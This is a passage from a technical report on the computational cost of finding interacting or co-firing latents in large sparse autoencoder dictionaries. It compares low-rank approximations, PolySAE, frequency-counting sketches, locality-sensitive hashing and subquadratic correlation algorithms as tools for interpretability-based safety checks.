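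A pair test that keeps C fixed finds an interaction of −2 or +2, depending on C. The two values cancel only when the test averages over C. Averaging over the other latents is usually an advantage, but here it hides the effect. A program could look for such cases by recording how much a pair's interaction varies as well as its average.

Geneticists have tested how well their tools find similar cases. *Evaluating the detection ability of a range of epistasis detection methods* used simulated data with "pure" interactions, in which no variant has an effect on its own. Two of the best tools found 21% and 20% of the pure interactions between three variants. When single variants also had effects, the best tool found 57%. MPI3SNP, which searches every triple, was among the best tools for three variants, according to a *Correction* by Russ, Williams and colleagues (2023). They had originally reported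 that it found none of the three-variant interactions, because they had misread its column numbers by one.

### Parity among rare latents

Real latents are on far less than half the time, which makes parity much easier to detect. If each is on for one token in 40,000, B and C are nearly always off when A fires. The output is therefore almost always 1 when A is on, so even a test of single latents finds a strong effect. A test of A and B together finds an interaction of −2, because C is nearly always off.

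Only the case with all three latents on remains undetected. The three single effects and three pair interactions add up to a predicted output of 3 − 6 = −3, but the true output is 1. If the latents are independent, this case occurs once in 6.4×10^13 tokens. Parity could still go undetected within a narrow kind of text, such as contracts, if each latent were on about half the time there.

A more worrying case for rare latents is an output that appears only when all three latents are on. Switching on just one or two of them does nothing, so single and pair tests of this kind miss it. On a token where all three fire, removing any one would stop the behaviour, so a single test would be enough, but ordinary text may not contain such a token.

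### Do language models compute such things?

There is some evidence that models represent parity for two features, also called their XOR, which is true when exactly one of them is present. A simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activation vector's entries can't read the XOR from the directions of the two features alone. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, a post from January 2024, reports experiments on whether such classifiers can read XORs of arbitrary features from language models. The author expected to find that they can't, but the results supported the claim that they can, even where the model had no obvious use for the XOR.

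This doesn't mean that models have a dedicated computation for the parity of every set. N features have about 2^N sets, each with its own parity, so even 100 features would give about 10^30 parities. In response to this counting argument, *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* suggests that XORs may be a side effect of other computation. One suggested mechanism is interference. When a network packs many calculations into the same neurons, its representation of one feature depends somewhat on which others are present, so a classifier could read an XOR that the model never uses. The evidence is also about pairs of concepts, which gives little reason to assume the same for triples of SAE latents.

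Studies of words in a prompt suggest that pure parity is uncommon. Butler and colleagues write a model's output as a sum of parity terms, one for each set of words. A pure three-way parity would give one large term for the three words together and none for the pairs or single words among them. But in a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, on average more than 80% of the sets formed by dropping one word from a large term's set also had terms among the largest. This average includes single words, which leave the empty set when dropped. The empty set's term is the model's average output, so when that is large, single words always raise the average, and the figure for triples could be lower.

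*Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) likewise found that the average strength of high-order interactions was usually close to zero in three language models with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters. But the average over all sets of a given size can be close to zero even if a few sets have strong interactions, and the purpose of a safety check would be to find those few.

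The most direct evidence about latents comes from Ma and colleagues' experiments on simple behaviours. There, the effects of single latents and pairs usually left little for triples to explain, though we can infer little from this about three rare latents that almost never fire together.

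## Can a low-rank form stand in for the full table?

A low-rank form describes each latent by r numbers instead of the n scores in its row of the table. For direction scores, the decoder is already an exact low-rank form, with r = 4,096 in the reference case. A smaller r gives an approximation, and its usefulness depends on which scores it gets wrong.

### The truncated decomposition

The standard way to shorten a table is the singular value decomposition. For a table of direction scores G, it gives

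G = σ_1 v_1 v_1ᵀ + σ_2 v_2 v_2ᵀ + …

Each v is a unit vector with one entry per latent, at right angles to the other v's. The singular values σ_1, σ_2, ... are ordered from largest to smallest. Each term is a simple pattern across the whole table, and the squares of its entries add up to its σ². Truncating the decomposition means keeping only the first r terms.

Keeping only the r largest singular values in the table's singular value decomposition gives the smallest total squared error (the sum of squared differences over all entries) possible for a table of rank r. Budzinskiy (2023), in *On the distance to low-rank matrices in the maximum norm*, credits this guarantee to theorems by Schmidt, Eckart and Young, and Mirsky. The error equals the sum of the squares of the dropped singular values.

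To use the truncated form, a program multiplies each v by the square root of its σ, which gives every latent a list of r numbers. The approximate score of two latents is the dot product of their lists. The lists hold nr numbers in total, and a lookup takes about 2r FLOP. With r = 410, a tenth of d, the lists take up 3.3 gigabytes and a lookup takes 820 FLOP, both about a tenth of what the decoder needs. An asymmetric table, such as one of virtual weights, needs two lists per latent.

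Finding the truncated form doesn't require computing G. The singular values of G are also those of W_dec W_decᵀ, which has only 4,096 rows and columns. Building this smaller table takes about 7×10^13 FLOP, a thousandth of the compute for G.

If the directions were random, the singular values of G would all be close to n/d, or 977, and the largest tenth (410 terms) would account for only about a tenth of G's squared size. Real dictionaries have less even singular values. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) examined three TopK SAEs and found that the eigenvalues of the decoder's covariance matrix, which correspond closely to the singular values of G, roughly follow a power law. The m-th largest is proportional to 1/m^α, with α between 0.54 and 0.72. If the reference dictionary followed the same law, 410 terms would keep 80 to 96% of G's squared size,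 which is a good approximation by that measure.

### A strong pair that barely affects the error

Total squared error is a poor measure for a safety search. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have an average squared dot product of 1/4,096. The full table has 1.6×10^13 entries, so the squares of chance overlaps add up to about 4×10^9. The power laws above imply a total for the table roughly three to ten times as large.

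Suppose two latents have a cosine similarity of 0.9. This score appears twice in the table and adds 2 × 0.81, or 1.62, to the table's squared size. Replacing it with zero would add four parts in ten billion to the relative error. An approximation that captured 99.99% of the squared size could still miss about 240,000 such pairs.

Whether truncation loses the pair depends on the directions of its two latents. Truncation keeps the r directions in activation space along which all the latents together have the most squared length, and deletes everything else from every latent. Along any one direction, the pair contributes at most 1.9 to that total, while 4 million random latents contribute about 977, so the pair has almost no influence on which directions truncation keeps. The pair's score stays at 0.9 if both latents lie within the span of the kept directions, and falls to zero if both lie entirely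 outside it.

Most pairs would be somewhere in between. With random directions and r = 410, a score of 0.9 would shrink to about 0.09. Chance scores would also shrink, to around 0.005, so the pair would still stand out. The pairs at risk are those whose latents lie mostly in directions that few other latents use, which may well be true of a latent for something rare and unusual.

Low-rank forms are much better at preserving structure that many latents share. Suppose 10,000 latents respond to French text, and any two of them have a cosine similarity of 0.1. Together, their scores add 10^6 to the squared size, about 600,000 times as much as the pair. The group also adds 1,000 to the sum for its shared direction, which roughly doubles that sum, so truncation would keep that direction before nearly all others. A truncated table is therefore suitable for finding the large families of features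 that Olah hoped to study, but it can't rule out an isolated pair.

### Limiting the error of every score

Udell and Townsend (2017), in *Why are Big Data Matrices Approximately Low Rank?*, argue that data analysis usually calls for a different guarantee, one that limits the largest error in any single entry. Such guarantees exist. For tables of dot products between latents' own lists, which include both direction scores and co-firing counts, Budzinskiy cites a theorem that a rank of

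9 log(n) / (ε² − ε³)

is enough to keep every error below ε times the largest entry.

For direction scores, the largest entry is 1. In the reference case, the formula gives a rank of about 2,200 for errors up to 0.3, 4,300 for errors up to 0.2 and 15,200 for errors up to 0.1. The exact form has rank 4,096, so the theorem guarantees a saving only if errors of more than about 0.2 are acceptable. A smaller rank may work in practice, but according to Budzinskiy, finding the best approximation by this measure is NP-hard even at rank 1, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist. The theorem's proof instead uses random projections, which give a good approximation but not the best one.

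The two kinds of guarantee can require very different ranks. Budzinskiy's example is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Co-firing tables look a lot like it. For an identity matrix with 4 million rows, getting the relative error (the square root of the total squared error divided by the sum of the squared entries) down to 0.1 takes a rank of 3.96 million, while keeping every entry within 0.1 of its true value takes a rank of only 15,200.

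### Co-firing tables can have a much higher rank

A table of direction scores can't have a rank above d, but a co-firing table can. For example, four latents in a plane might point north, east, south and west, with only one active at a time. Their directions have two coordinates each, so the table of dot products has rank 2. But no two latents fire together, so the co-firing table has four non-zero entries, all on its diagonal, and has rank 4. Choosing which latents are active isn't linear, so the limit of d doesn't apply to the co-firing table. With enough text, its rank can be as high as the number of latents.

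In the reference case, each latent fires about 250,000 times, which is its diagonal entry in the table, while two independent latents fire together about 6 times. Rescaling the table to put ones on the diagonal makes a typical off-diagonal entry 0.000025, so the table is close to the identity matrix, and truncation would need nearly full rank to reproduce it. The theorem for single entries reduces storage from 32 terabytes to 122 gigabytes by using a list of 15,200 numbers for each latent. But an error of 0.1 is equivalent to 25,000 joint firings, and 33 are enough to show that two average latents are related.

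A program could store the diagonal separately and approximate only the rest. The counts expected by chance, T × p_i × p_j, form a table of rank 1, so the first term of the decomposition would mostly record how often each latent fires. Subtracting that term still leaves chance variation in the counts, which produces millions of singular values, the largest about 10,000. An isolated pair would need thousands of excess joint firings to stand out, because the singular value it adds is about equal to the number of those firings.

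Uneven firing rates make this worse. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* found that, except among the rarest latents, a latent's firing frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its frequency rank. Over 10^10 tokens, two latents that each fire on half of the tokens would fire together 2.5×10^9 times by chance. The square of that one count is larger than the sum of the squared counts for all pairs of average latents, so truncation would reproduce it first.

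Research on networks suggests that small clusters are hard to preserve too. Seshadhri and Stolman (2020), in *The impossibility of low rank representations for triangle-rich complex networks*, studied networks in which most members have few links but their neighbours are often linked to each other. They proved that if each member is represented by a list of numbers, and dot products between the lists determine the links, each list must be nearly as long as the number of members. *Node Embeddings and Exact Low-Rank Representations of Complex Networks* (2020), a reply to that paper, contrasts this with the known result that low-rank approximations can estimate the total number of triangles in a network. The difficulty is in preserving triangles among members that have few links. In a co-firing network, those would be small groups of latents that fire with each other and little else, like the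 "some of" and "all of" cluster that Clarke and colleagues found.

### Measurements of effective rank

The researchers behind *From Flat to Hierarchical* measured how varied co-firing is in practice. They multiplied the table of activations by its own transpose, which weights each joint firing by its strength, and calculated the effective rank of the result:

exp(−Σ p_m log p_m).

Here p_m is the m-th eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. If ten eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is 10. If one eigenvalue is far larger than the others combined, the effective rank is close to 1.

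In tests on vision models, the dictionaries had 25 latents per dimension. As more latents became active, the effective rank soon levelled off for standard SAEs, which kept using similar combinations, but rose steadily for the paper's design, which selects latents one at a time. The language tests used a small transformer trained on children's stories, with four latents per dimension. There, the effective rank for the paper's design rose and then fell. For a ReLU SAE it declined and levelled off, and for a TopK SAE it fell slowly until the number of active latents passed the number used in training, then dropped sharply.

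So the complexity of a co-firing table depends on the type of SAE as well as on the model. But a low effective rank doesn't mean that a low-rank form would keep the important pairs. Suppose one eigenvalue accounts for 90% of the total, and a million others share the remaining 10% equally. The effective rank is then only 5.5, even though there are a million smaller patterns, and an isolated pair would probably be one of them. The dictionaries in these tests were also far less crowded than the reference dictionary, which has almost 1,000 latents per dimension.

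A low rank may not reflect meaningful structure. Udell and Townsend show that large tables of many kinds are close to low-rank regardless of what produced them, and warn against attributing this to a few underlying topics. One safeguard is to compare the table's eigenvalues with those of random or shuffled tables. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) does this for an SAE trained on a vision model, using a random table with the same sparsity and a table that keeps the diagonal but shuffles the off-diagonal values among pairs. If the real table's eigenvalues differ from the shuffled table's, the specific pairings must matter.

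For some latents, a low-rank summary might be more reliable than individual pair scores. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compares SAEs trained from different random starting points. In tests where the correct features were known, features spread over the full space reappeared reliably from one SAE to the next, but features confined to a low-rank part of it did not. A score for a pair of latents is of little use if they may not reappear in another SAE, but the space they share may be stable.

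### Learning a low-rank table of interactions

Instead of compressing a finished table, PolySAE learns one in low-rank form while the SAE trains. Koromilas and colleagues presented it at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. The encoder is that of an ordinary SAE. Each latent i also has a list of learned numbers u_i, and the decoder first adds up the lists of the active latents, weighted by their activations:

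s = z_1 u_1 + z_2 u_2 + … + z_n u_n.

It then reconstructs the activation vector as

x̂ = b + C_1 s + λ_2 C_2 (t ∗ t) + λ_3 C_3 (t ∗ t ∗ t).

Here t consists of the first few entries of s (64 of 768 for GPT-2 small), and ∗ multiplies lists entry by entry. The matrices C_1, C_2 and C_3 and the numbers λ_2 and λ_3 are learned. When λ_2 and λ_3 are zero, this is an ordinary SAE in which latent i has the direction C_1 u_i.

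The m-th entry of t is the sum of z_i u_im over the active latents, so its square contains z_i z_j u_im u_jm for every active pair. The decoder therefore covers all pairs by squaring 64 numbers, and all triples by cubing them. Up to a constant factor, each pair adds the vector C_2 (u_i ∗ u_j), scaled by the product of its two activations. The length of C_2 (u_i ∗ u_j), multiplied by λ_2, is the pair's interaction strength.

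The extra terms need few parameters because they reuse the lists that already define the ordinary directions. For GPT-2 small, with 16,384 latents, they add about 690,000 parameters to 25 million, or 2.7%. Training took 108 minutes instead of 90. The number of extra parameters depends on d, not n, so their share shrinks as the dictionary grows. In the reference case, with lists shortened to 256 numbers (about the proportion that Koromilas and colleagues recommend), the share would be 0.06%.

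Scoring all 8×10^12 pairs is also feasible. The squared interaction strength can be written as a dot product of two longer lists, one containing products of u_i's entries and the other products of u_j's entries. With 256 numbers per latent, scoring every pair this way would take about 5×10^17 FLOP, or 22 minutes on one GPU at the usual rate.

### What the interaction terms improve

The reported gain of about 8 points comes from classifiers that use a single latent to recognise a concept, such as a programming language or the topic of a news article. It is an average over 12 combinations of language model and SAE type, and it was smaller in larger models: nearly 12 points for GPT-2 small, 9 to 10 for the two Pythia models and 3 for Gemma 2 2B. With five latents, the average lead falls to 5.5 points, and the ordinary version of Gemma's TopK SAE is 7 points ahead of the PolySAE version. PolySAE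 seems partly to concentrate in one latent the information that an ordinary SAE spreads over several.

PolySAE did not improve reconstruction. Its error was higher than the ordinary SAE's in seven of the 12 combinations, equal in two and lower in three, and the differences were all small. This is surprising, because PolySAE's decoder can do everything an ordinary SAE's decoder can and more. If products of activations explained much of what ordinary SAEs miss, the error should have fallen.

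Lengthening the shared lists beyond 64 numbers didn't reduce GPT-2's error. Koromilas and colleagues conclude that 64 are enough to capture the interactions, but the interactions may instead contribute little to reconstruction at any rank. One comparison supports the low-rank form. Cutting the rank reduced the parameters by 65% and lowered the classifiers' score by only a point, and a further constraint on the lists more than recovered that loss.

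### The search for pairs and triples

The researchers searched for interesting pairs among the 10,000 latents in GPT-2's dictionary with the most total activation, which form 5×10^7 pairs. This left out 63% of the dictionary's pairs, including all those between rarely active latents. They found non-negligible interaction strengths for 292,361 pairs. GPT-4o-mini then read passages where both latents fire for 70,000 of these pairs, and scored each pair on how well it matched the concept that the two latents suggest together. Of these, 8,550 (12%) scored above 0.9. In one pair, a latent for economics and a latent for magazines fired together on the name of the *Economist*. The 12% is hard to interpret without a figure for randomly chosen pairs that fire together.

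In an ordinary SAE, the covariance of two latents' activations has a correlation of 0.82 with how often they fire together. For PolySAE's interaction strengths, that correlation is near zero, which the researchers take as a sign that the strengths capture how meanings combine. That may be right, but random scores would also have a correlation near zero, so the evidence has to come from the judged examples.

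The search for triples only extended pairs already selected for high interaction strength and few joint firings. Wherever such a pair fired, the search scored every other active latent as a possible third member and kept the best one. The results include "Investing.com", from latents for "-ing", the stock market and investment. This method takes little work, but it misses any triple that contains none of the selected pairs. Scoring all 7×10^11 triples in this dictionary would take only about eight seconds on a GPU, but reading the results would be much harder.

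### Do the weights describe the model's computation?

PolySAE learns to reconstruct activation vectors at one layer, without information about how later layers use them. A strong interaction therefore means that the vector tends to contain something extra when two latents are active together. An earlier layer may have added it by combining the two concepts, in which case the interaction weight reflects real computation. The weight may also correct for an SAE that divides concepts up badly.

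The weights can also miss interactions that matter. If "star" and "coffee" only add together at the layer where PolySAE is applied, and a later layer combines them into "Starbucks", the interaction weight can be zero while the causal interaction is large. Missing an interaction is the more serious error for a safety check, because the danger comes from what the model goes on to do.

Koromilas and colleagues tested whether their directions influence GPT-2. For each of 27 combined concepts, they steered the model with a pair of latents on 12 prompts and measured how highly it ranked a target word. The target word ranked higher than it did without steering in 230 of the 324 cases and lower in three. PolySAE's directions also did better than an ordinary SAE's for 21 of the 27 concepts. When steered with latents for Canada and oil, for example, the model completed a sentence about a controversial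 pipeline with "Keystone XL".

However, the PolySAE experiment added only the sum of the two latents' ordinary directions, C_1 u_i + C_1 u_j, and left out the interaction direction C_2 (u_i ∗ u_j). It therefore shows that PolySAE learns useful single latents, but not whether the interaction weights predict anything about the model's behaviour.

Testing this on GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, would take about 7×10^17 FLOP, or half an hour on one GPU. That covers the four runs for each of the 292,361 pairs in 20 passages of 128 tokens each. If pairs with high weights had larger causal interactions than random pairs that fire together equally often, researchers could use the learned table to help choose which pairs to test in a larger model.

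## Can the strongest pairs be found without scoring the rest?

Low-rank forms tend to lose isolated pairs because they approximate the whole table at once. Search methods look only for the highest-scoring pairs and leave the rest unscored. In the reference case, however, exact methods are already fast. Comparing every pair of directions takes 164 seconds on one GPU, and sparse counting takes 14 hours on one server. Saving storage is therefore often more useful than saving compute.

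### Counting in fixed memory

A four-byte count for every pair takes up 32 terabytes. The Misra–Gries algorithm, for which *An Evaluation of Software Sketches* (2023) cites a 1982 paper by Misra and Gries, uses a fixed number of counters instead. Each counter carries the name of the pair it is currently counting. As *A High-Performance Algorithm for Identifying Frequent Items in Data Streams* (2017) describes it, the program does one of three things for every joint firing:

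- If the pair already has a counter, it adds 1.
- If the pair has no counter but one is free, it gives that counter to the pair and sets it to 1.
- If no counter is free, it subtracts 1 from every counter and frees those that reach zero.

The final counts are sometimes too low but never too high. With m counters and N joint firings, a count falls short by at most N/(m + 1). Each round of subtraction cancels m + 1 joint firings, one from every counter plus the one that has just arrived, so there can be at most N/(m + 1) rounds. Each round lowers a pair's count by at most 1.

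The reference case has 5×10^13 joint firings, so with 10^10 counters, each pair's count is too low by at most about 5,000. Every pair that fires together more often than that still has a counter at the end. At 12 bytes each, the counters take 120 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a large server. Some of the pairs left with counters will have fired together less often, but a second pass over the text gives exact counts for all of them. The method doesn't save time, because the program still processes every joint firing.

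A pair is sure to survive if its two latents fire together at least 5,000 times. An average latent fires 250,000 times, so two average latents reach that threshold if they fire together on 2% of those tokens. A latent that fires only 1,000 times can't reach it, even if it always fires with the same partner. Adding counters lowers the threshold. Two average latents need 33 joint firings to look related, and catching every pair with at least that many would take 1.5×10^12 counters, or 18 terabytes. For rare latents, four joint firings can be enough, but catching every pair with four would take more counters than there are pairs.

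Many of the pairs with more than 5,000 co-occurrences will be unrelated. Two independent latents will exceed that count by chance if each fires on more than about one token in 1,400. If firing rates fell off as word frequencies do, roughly 10,000 latents would be that common, and they would form about 50 million pairs.

Uneven rates allow a tighter limit on the error. *Sublime* (2026) gives one that subtracts the joint firings of the i most frequent pairs from N, and i from the number of counters. If the most frequent billion pairs accounted for half of all joint firings, the largest possible shortfall would drop from 4,950 to 2,750. The limit is much worse for triples, because the same 10^10 counters are guaranteed to find only those that fire together more than 162,000 times, which is 65% of an average latent's firings.

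Sampling is less likely to miss strong pairs of rare latents. In *Finding Associations and Computing Similarity via Biased Pair Sampling*, Campagna and Pagh (2009) record each joint firing with a probability that depends on how common the two items are. Suppose the program records each joint firing of latents i and j with probability 100/√(c_i c_j), where c_i and c_j are their firing counts. It then records about one in 2,500 joint firings for two average latents, and one in ten for two latents that fire 1,000 times each. If the latents fire together on a tenth of their tokens, the expected number of recorded joint firings is ten in both cases.

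If all latents fired at the average rate, there would be about 2×10^10 records, taking up 240 gigabytes at 12 bytes each. Two independent latents would produce only 0.0025 records on average, so five records for a pair would be strong evidence that its latents are not independent. Campagna and Pagh report speedups of more than tenfold on standard datasets. The method can miss pairs by chance, though, and it still needs enough text for related latents to fire together several times.

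### The count sketch

A count sketch has b buckets, each holding one number shared by many pairs. A hash function, which turns a pair's name into an effectively random number, assigns each pair a bucket and a sign, +1 or −1. Whenever the two features in a pair fire together, the program adds the pair's sign to its bucket. To estimate the pair's count, it multiplies the number in the bucket by the same sign. This relies on the contributions of the other pairs in the bucket cancelling out.

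Other pairs in the bucket have random signs, so on average they add nothing to the estimate. *Compressed Matrix Multiplication* (Pagh, 2011) shows that the variance of the estimate is at most the sum of the squares of all entries in the table, divided by b. If the latents in the reference case were independent and fired at the average rate, the squares would add up to about 3.6×10^14. With b = 10^10 buckets, the typical error would be √36,000, or about 190 joint firings.

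Taking the median of several sketches with different hash functions makes large errors much less likely. Five sketches of this size take 200 gigabytes at four bytes per bucket. A pair would need about 800 joint firings to stand out from chance errors among all 8×10^12 pairs, compared with 5,000 for Misra–Gries. Very common pairs add less error than their squared counts suggest, because each affects only one bucket per sketch and the median usually removes its effect. Pagh's limit for the median leaves out the b/20 largest entries, or 500 million here.

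Unlike the counters, the buckets do not record which pairs they contain. The program could look up all 8×10^12 pairs in all five sketches, which takes about 11 hours at a billion lookups per second. Pagh instead keeps extra sketches that each include only some of the latents, chosen by the digits of a binary code. The program can then identify the two latents by checking which of these sketches have a large value in a given bucket. Identifying one of 4 million latents takes 22 binary digits, so identifying two takes at least 44 extra sketches, and more to correct errors.

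*Active Sampling Count Sketch (ASCS) for Online Sparse Estimation* (Dai, Desai and colleagues, 2020) looked for correlations in a DNA dataset with 1.44×10^14 pairs, 18 times as many as in the reference case. Storing every correlation would have taken half a petabyte, but the sketch used 2 gigabytes and took 12 to 15 hours. The top thousand pairs it found had an average correlation close to 1, compared with 0.35 for those from an ordinary count sketch of the same size.

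The difference comes from leaving out pairs that look weak. The program first adds every pair to the sketch, then adds only those whose estimates pass a rising cut-off, so less noise accumulates in the buckets. However, a pair of rare latents that hasn't fired together by the end of the first stage may never be added. The average correlation measures only whether the pairs found are strong, so a method could score well while missing many other strong pairs.

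### Multiplying without forming the table

Pagh's main contribution is a way to fill the sketch without going through the pairs one by one. He uses two hash functions, h_1 and h_2, and puts the pair (i, j) in bucket h_1(i) + h_2(j), starting again from zero after the last bucket. Multiplying powers of x adds their exponents, so if latent i is written as x² and latent j as x⁵, their product is x⁷ and the pair goes in bucket 7. The program writes all the latents as two polynomials, one for each hash function, and multiplies them. This produces a term for every pair and adds up the terms that fall in the same bucket.

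The fast Fourier transform multiplies two such polynomials in about b log b steps, however many pairs they contain. This saves a lot of computation when b log b is much less than the number of pairs. But for firings in the reference case, adding the pairs to the sketch directly takes far fewer steps, because one token has only 4,950 active pairs, while a transform over 10^10 buckets takes about 3×10^11 steps.

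The sketch doesn't help with directions either. The squared dot products of 4 million random directions add up to about 4×10^9, so a typical error of 0.1 requires 4×10^11 buckets. Even with only one transform for each of the 4,096 coordinates and one FLOP per step, this takes 6×10^16 FLOP, about the same as computing every dot product exactly. The sketch would also take up 1.6 terabytes, while the decoder, which gives exact scores, takes up 33 gigabytes. *Engineering Compressed Matrix Multiplication with the Fast Walsh-Hadamard Transform* (2026) replaces the Fourier transform with one that uses only additions and subtractions. This makes each step faster, but the number of steps still grows as b log b, where b is the number of buckets.

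### Hashing similar directions

Locality-sensitive hashing is designed to put similar vectors in the same bucket, unlike an ordinary hash function. The simplest version for comparing directions picks a random direction and records whether each latent's dot product with it is positive or negative. Two latents at an angle θ get the same sign with probability 1 − θ/π, which is 50% for latents at right angles and 86% for latents with a cosine similarity of 0.9.

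Each latent gets a code of 18 signs, one for each of 18 random directions. The program compares only latents with the same code. Even a very similar pair usually differs in at least one sign, so the program repeats the process with new random directions. The figures below are for the reference case and assume that nearly all other pairs are close to right angles.

| Cosine similarity of the pair | Same sign | Signs per code | Rounds for a 99% chance of finding it | FLOP | Share of exact comparison |
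|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 86% | 18 | 73 | 6.1×10^13 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 16 | 3,020 | 4.6×10^15 | 7% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 15 | 10,600 | 2.6×10^16 | 40% |
| 0.2 | 56% | 15 | 24,700 | 6.2×10^16 | 94% |

Hashing finds near-duplicates with a thousandth of the compute, but the advantage disappears for weaker pairs. Each round of hashing must also read the decoder from memory, which takes about 10 milliseconds. At a similarity of 0.3, these reads bring the total time to nearly three minutes, the same as comparing every pair.

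Better hash functions improve on these figures. *Practical and Optimal LSH for Angular Distance* (2015) applies a random rotation to the vectors and records which coordinate axis each one ends up closest to, counting the positive and negative directions separately. This gives 8,192 possible codes in the reference case. The method's guarantee is almost as good as that of spherical hashing, which is theoretically optimal. Spherical hashing is impractical because computing a single code takes considerably longer than searching a million vectors directly, as *Foundations of Vector Retrieval* (2024) reports.

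Joubert objects that hashing methods don't find all the relationships that CoMet's users need. For pairs at the intended similarity, doubling the number of rounds mostly fixes this, raising the chance of finding each one from 99% to 99.99%. Weaker pairs are a bigger problem, because the 73 rounds that are enough for a similarity of 0.9 would find a pair at 0.5 only 5% of the time. Anyone who uses hashing therefore has to decide in advance how similar a pair must be to cause concern.

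Hashing also works less well for virtual weights between layers, because these depend on the vectors' lengths as well as the angle between them. According to *On the Complexity of Inner Product Similarity Join* (2015), dot products of vectors with different lengths do not allow standard locality-sensitive hashing. Versions that hash the two vectors in each pair differently can avoid this problem, but their guarantees are weak when the dot products are small compared with the vectors' lengths.

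Nearest-neighbour indexes are the more common choice. A typical index divides the vectors into clusters and compares each vector only with those in the closest few clusters. With 2,000 clusters of 2,000 latents each, comparing every latent with all the cluster centres and with the members of 20 clusters takes 1.4×10^15 FLOP, about a fiftieth of the exact comparison. *Billion-scale similarity search with GPUs* (Johnson, Douze and Jégou, 2017) reports linking each of a billion vectors to its approximate nearest neighbours in under 12 hours on four GPUs. That is 250 times as many vectors as in the reference dictionary.

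Such an index is not guaranteed to find any particular pair, but its users can estimate how much it misses by comparing 1,000 randomly chosen latents with the whole dictionary. This takes under a tenth of a second on a GPU and shows what share of those latents' true neighbours the index found. The sample might still contain none of the unusual latents that matter most.

### The xyz algorithm

Some searches look for pairs that together predict an outcome, rather than pairs that resemble each other. Thanei, Meinshausen and Shah (2016), in *The xyz algorithm for fast interaction search in high-dimensional data*, found a way to turn the first problem into the second. In the simplest version, every variable X_j and the outcome Y are either +1 or −1 in each observation. The strength of a pair is the share of observations in which

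Y = X_j × X_k.

Unrelated variables would give a strength of 0.5, and a strength of 1 means that the product of the two variables always equals the outcome. Multiplying each variable by the outcome gives Z_j = Y × X_j. Because all the values are +1 or −1, X_j × X_k = Y exactly when Z_j = X_k. A strong pair is therefore one where columns Z_j and X_k are nearly identical.

To find such columns, the program picks a small number M of observations at random and looks for columns that match on all of them. A pair of strength γ does so with probability γ^M. For each column, the program computes a randomly weighted sum of the chosen values, so that matching columns get the same total. It then sorts the totals to bring matching columns together, checks those pairs on the full data, and repeats the process with other observations.

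Suppose one pair among 4 million variables has a strength of 0.9 and every other pair has a strength of 0.5. With M = 25, the strong pair matches in 7% of repetitions, so 62 repetitions give a 99% chance of finding it. Each repetition also produces about 240,000 accidental matches, so the program checks around 15 million pairs in total instead of 8×10^12. In a genetic application, Thanei and colleagues screened more than 10^11 pairs in under 280 seconds on one processor core.

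The algorithm can find pairs in which neither variable has an effect of its own, which a search that starts from single variables would miss. It slows down as the target pair gets weaker. With a background strength of 0.55, the computation grows as n^1.17 for a target strength of 0.9 and as n^1.85 for 0.6. The guarantee covers any one pair above the chosen strength, but Thanei and colleagues note that it doesn't cover finding all of the n strongest pairs.

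They also prove that choosing a few observations is essential. Random projections that mix all the observations generally preserve distances well, but here they take quadratic time, even without counting the time to compute the projections.

The method fails on ordinary firings because latents are nearly always off. An average latent is off on all of 25 random tokens 99.94% of the time, so almost every column would match almost every other. The method suits data where each latent is on about half the time, such as data from the experiments in which Ma and colleagues removed random halves of the active latents.

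### Adding vectors together before comparing them

Hashing becomes slow for weak pairs because their codes match barely more often than those of other pairs. In *Finding Correlations in Subquadratic Time, with Applications to Learning Parities and Juntas*, Valiant avoids much of this slowdown by comparing groups. He starts with the light bulb problem, in which n bulbs blink at random, except for two that tend to blink together. The task is to find those two without comparing every pair.

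Valiant's algorithm divides the vectors into groups and adds up the vectors in each group. The dot product of two groups' sums equals the sum of the dot products of all pairs between the groups, so a correlated pair makes it larger. The algorithm then compares individual vectors only between groups whose sums have a large dot product. *A faster subquadratic algorithm for finding outlier correlations* (Karppa, Kaski and Kohonen, 2015) describes a version that gives each vector a random sign, so that the dot products of unrelated pairs mostly cancel.

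With random directions in the reference case, groups of nine latents would work for finding a pair with a cosine similarity of 0.9. Two groups have 81 pairs between them, each with a typical score of 1/64. With random signs, these scores typically add up to 0.14, so the pair's 0.9 stands out. Comparing groups reduces the number of comparisons 81-fold and the GPU time from 164 seconds to about two. But according to the power laws measured on SAEs, squared scores in real dictionaries are three to ten times larger, so the groups could contain only three to five latents. This would reduce the number of comparisons only 9-fold to 25-fold.

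To make larger groups possible, Valiant first increases the ratio of strong scores to weak ones. He replaces each vector with a longer one made of products of its entries, which raises every dot product to a power. Squaring, for example, turns a strong score of 0.9 into 0.81 but a weak score of 1/64 into 1/4,096. The longer vectors would be too large to use in full, so the program takes a random sample of their entries.

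For the light bulb problem, this takes about n^1.62 steps if there are enough observations, however weak the correlation is. Earlier methods, including hashing, needed close to n² steps as the correlation weakened. Karppa and colleagues reduced the exponent to about 1.58 when the background correlations are close to zero. *Generalizations of Matrix Multiplication can solve the Light Bulb Problem* (2023) combines a similar approach with hashing, so the search also gets faster when the correlation is stronger. *Explicit correlation amplifiers for finding outlier correlations in deterministic subquadratic time* (2016) removes the randomness, but its method takes more steps and fails when the correlation is extremely weak.

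In the reference case, n^1.62 is about 320 times smaller than n². However, these exponents rely on fast matrix multiplication methods that hardly anyone uses. Thanei and colleagues note that most of these methods have very large hidden overheads and no practical implementation. A subquadratic method can also save very little. In one example from Karppa and colleagues, separating correlations of 2^−100 from a background of 2^−101 takes about n^1.998 steps, which for 4 million latents is 3% fewer than n², before any hidden overhead.

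### Why no method can always be fast

The strong exponential time hypothesis, a widely believed conjecture, implies that no exact search method can be much faster than quadratic on every input. The hypothesis concerns k-SAT, a logic problem in which the task is to decide whether some choice of yes-or-no values for v variables meets a list of conditions, each involving at most k variables. There are 2^v possible choices, and under the hypothesis, no method is substantially better than trying them all when k is large enough.

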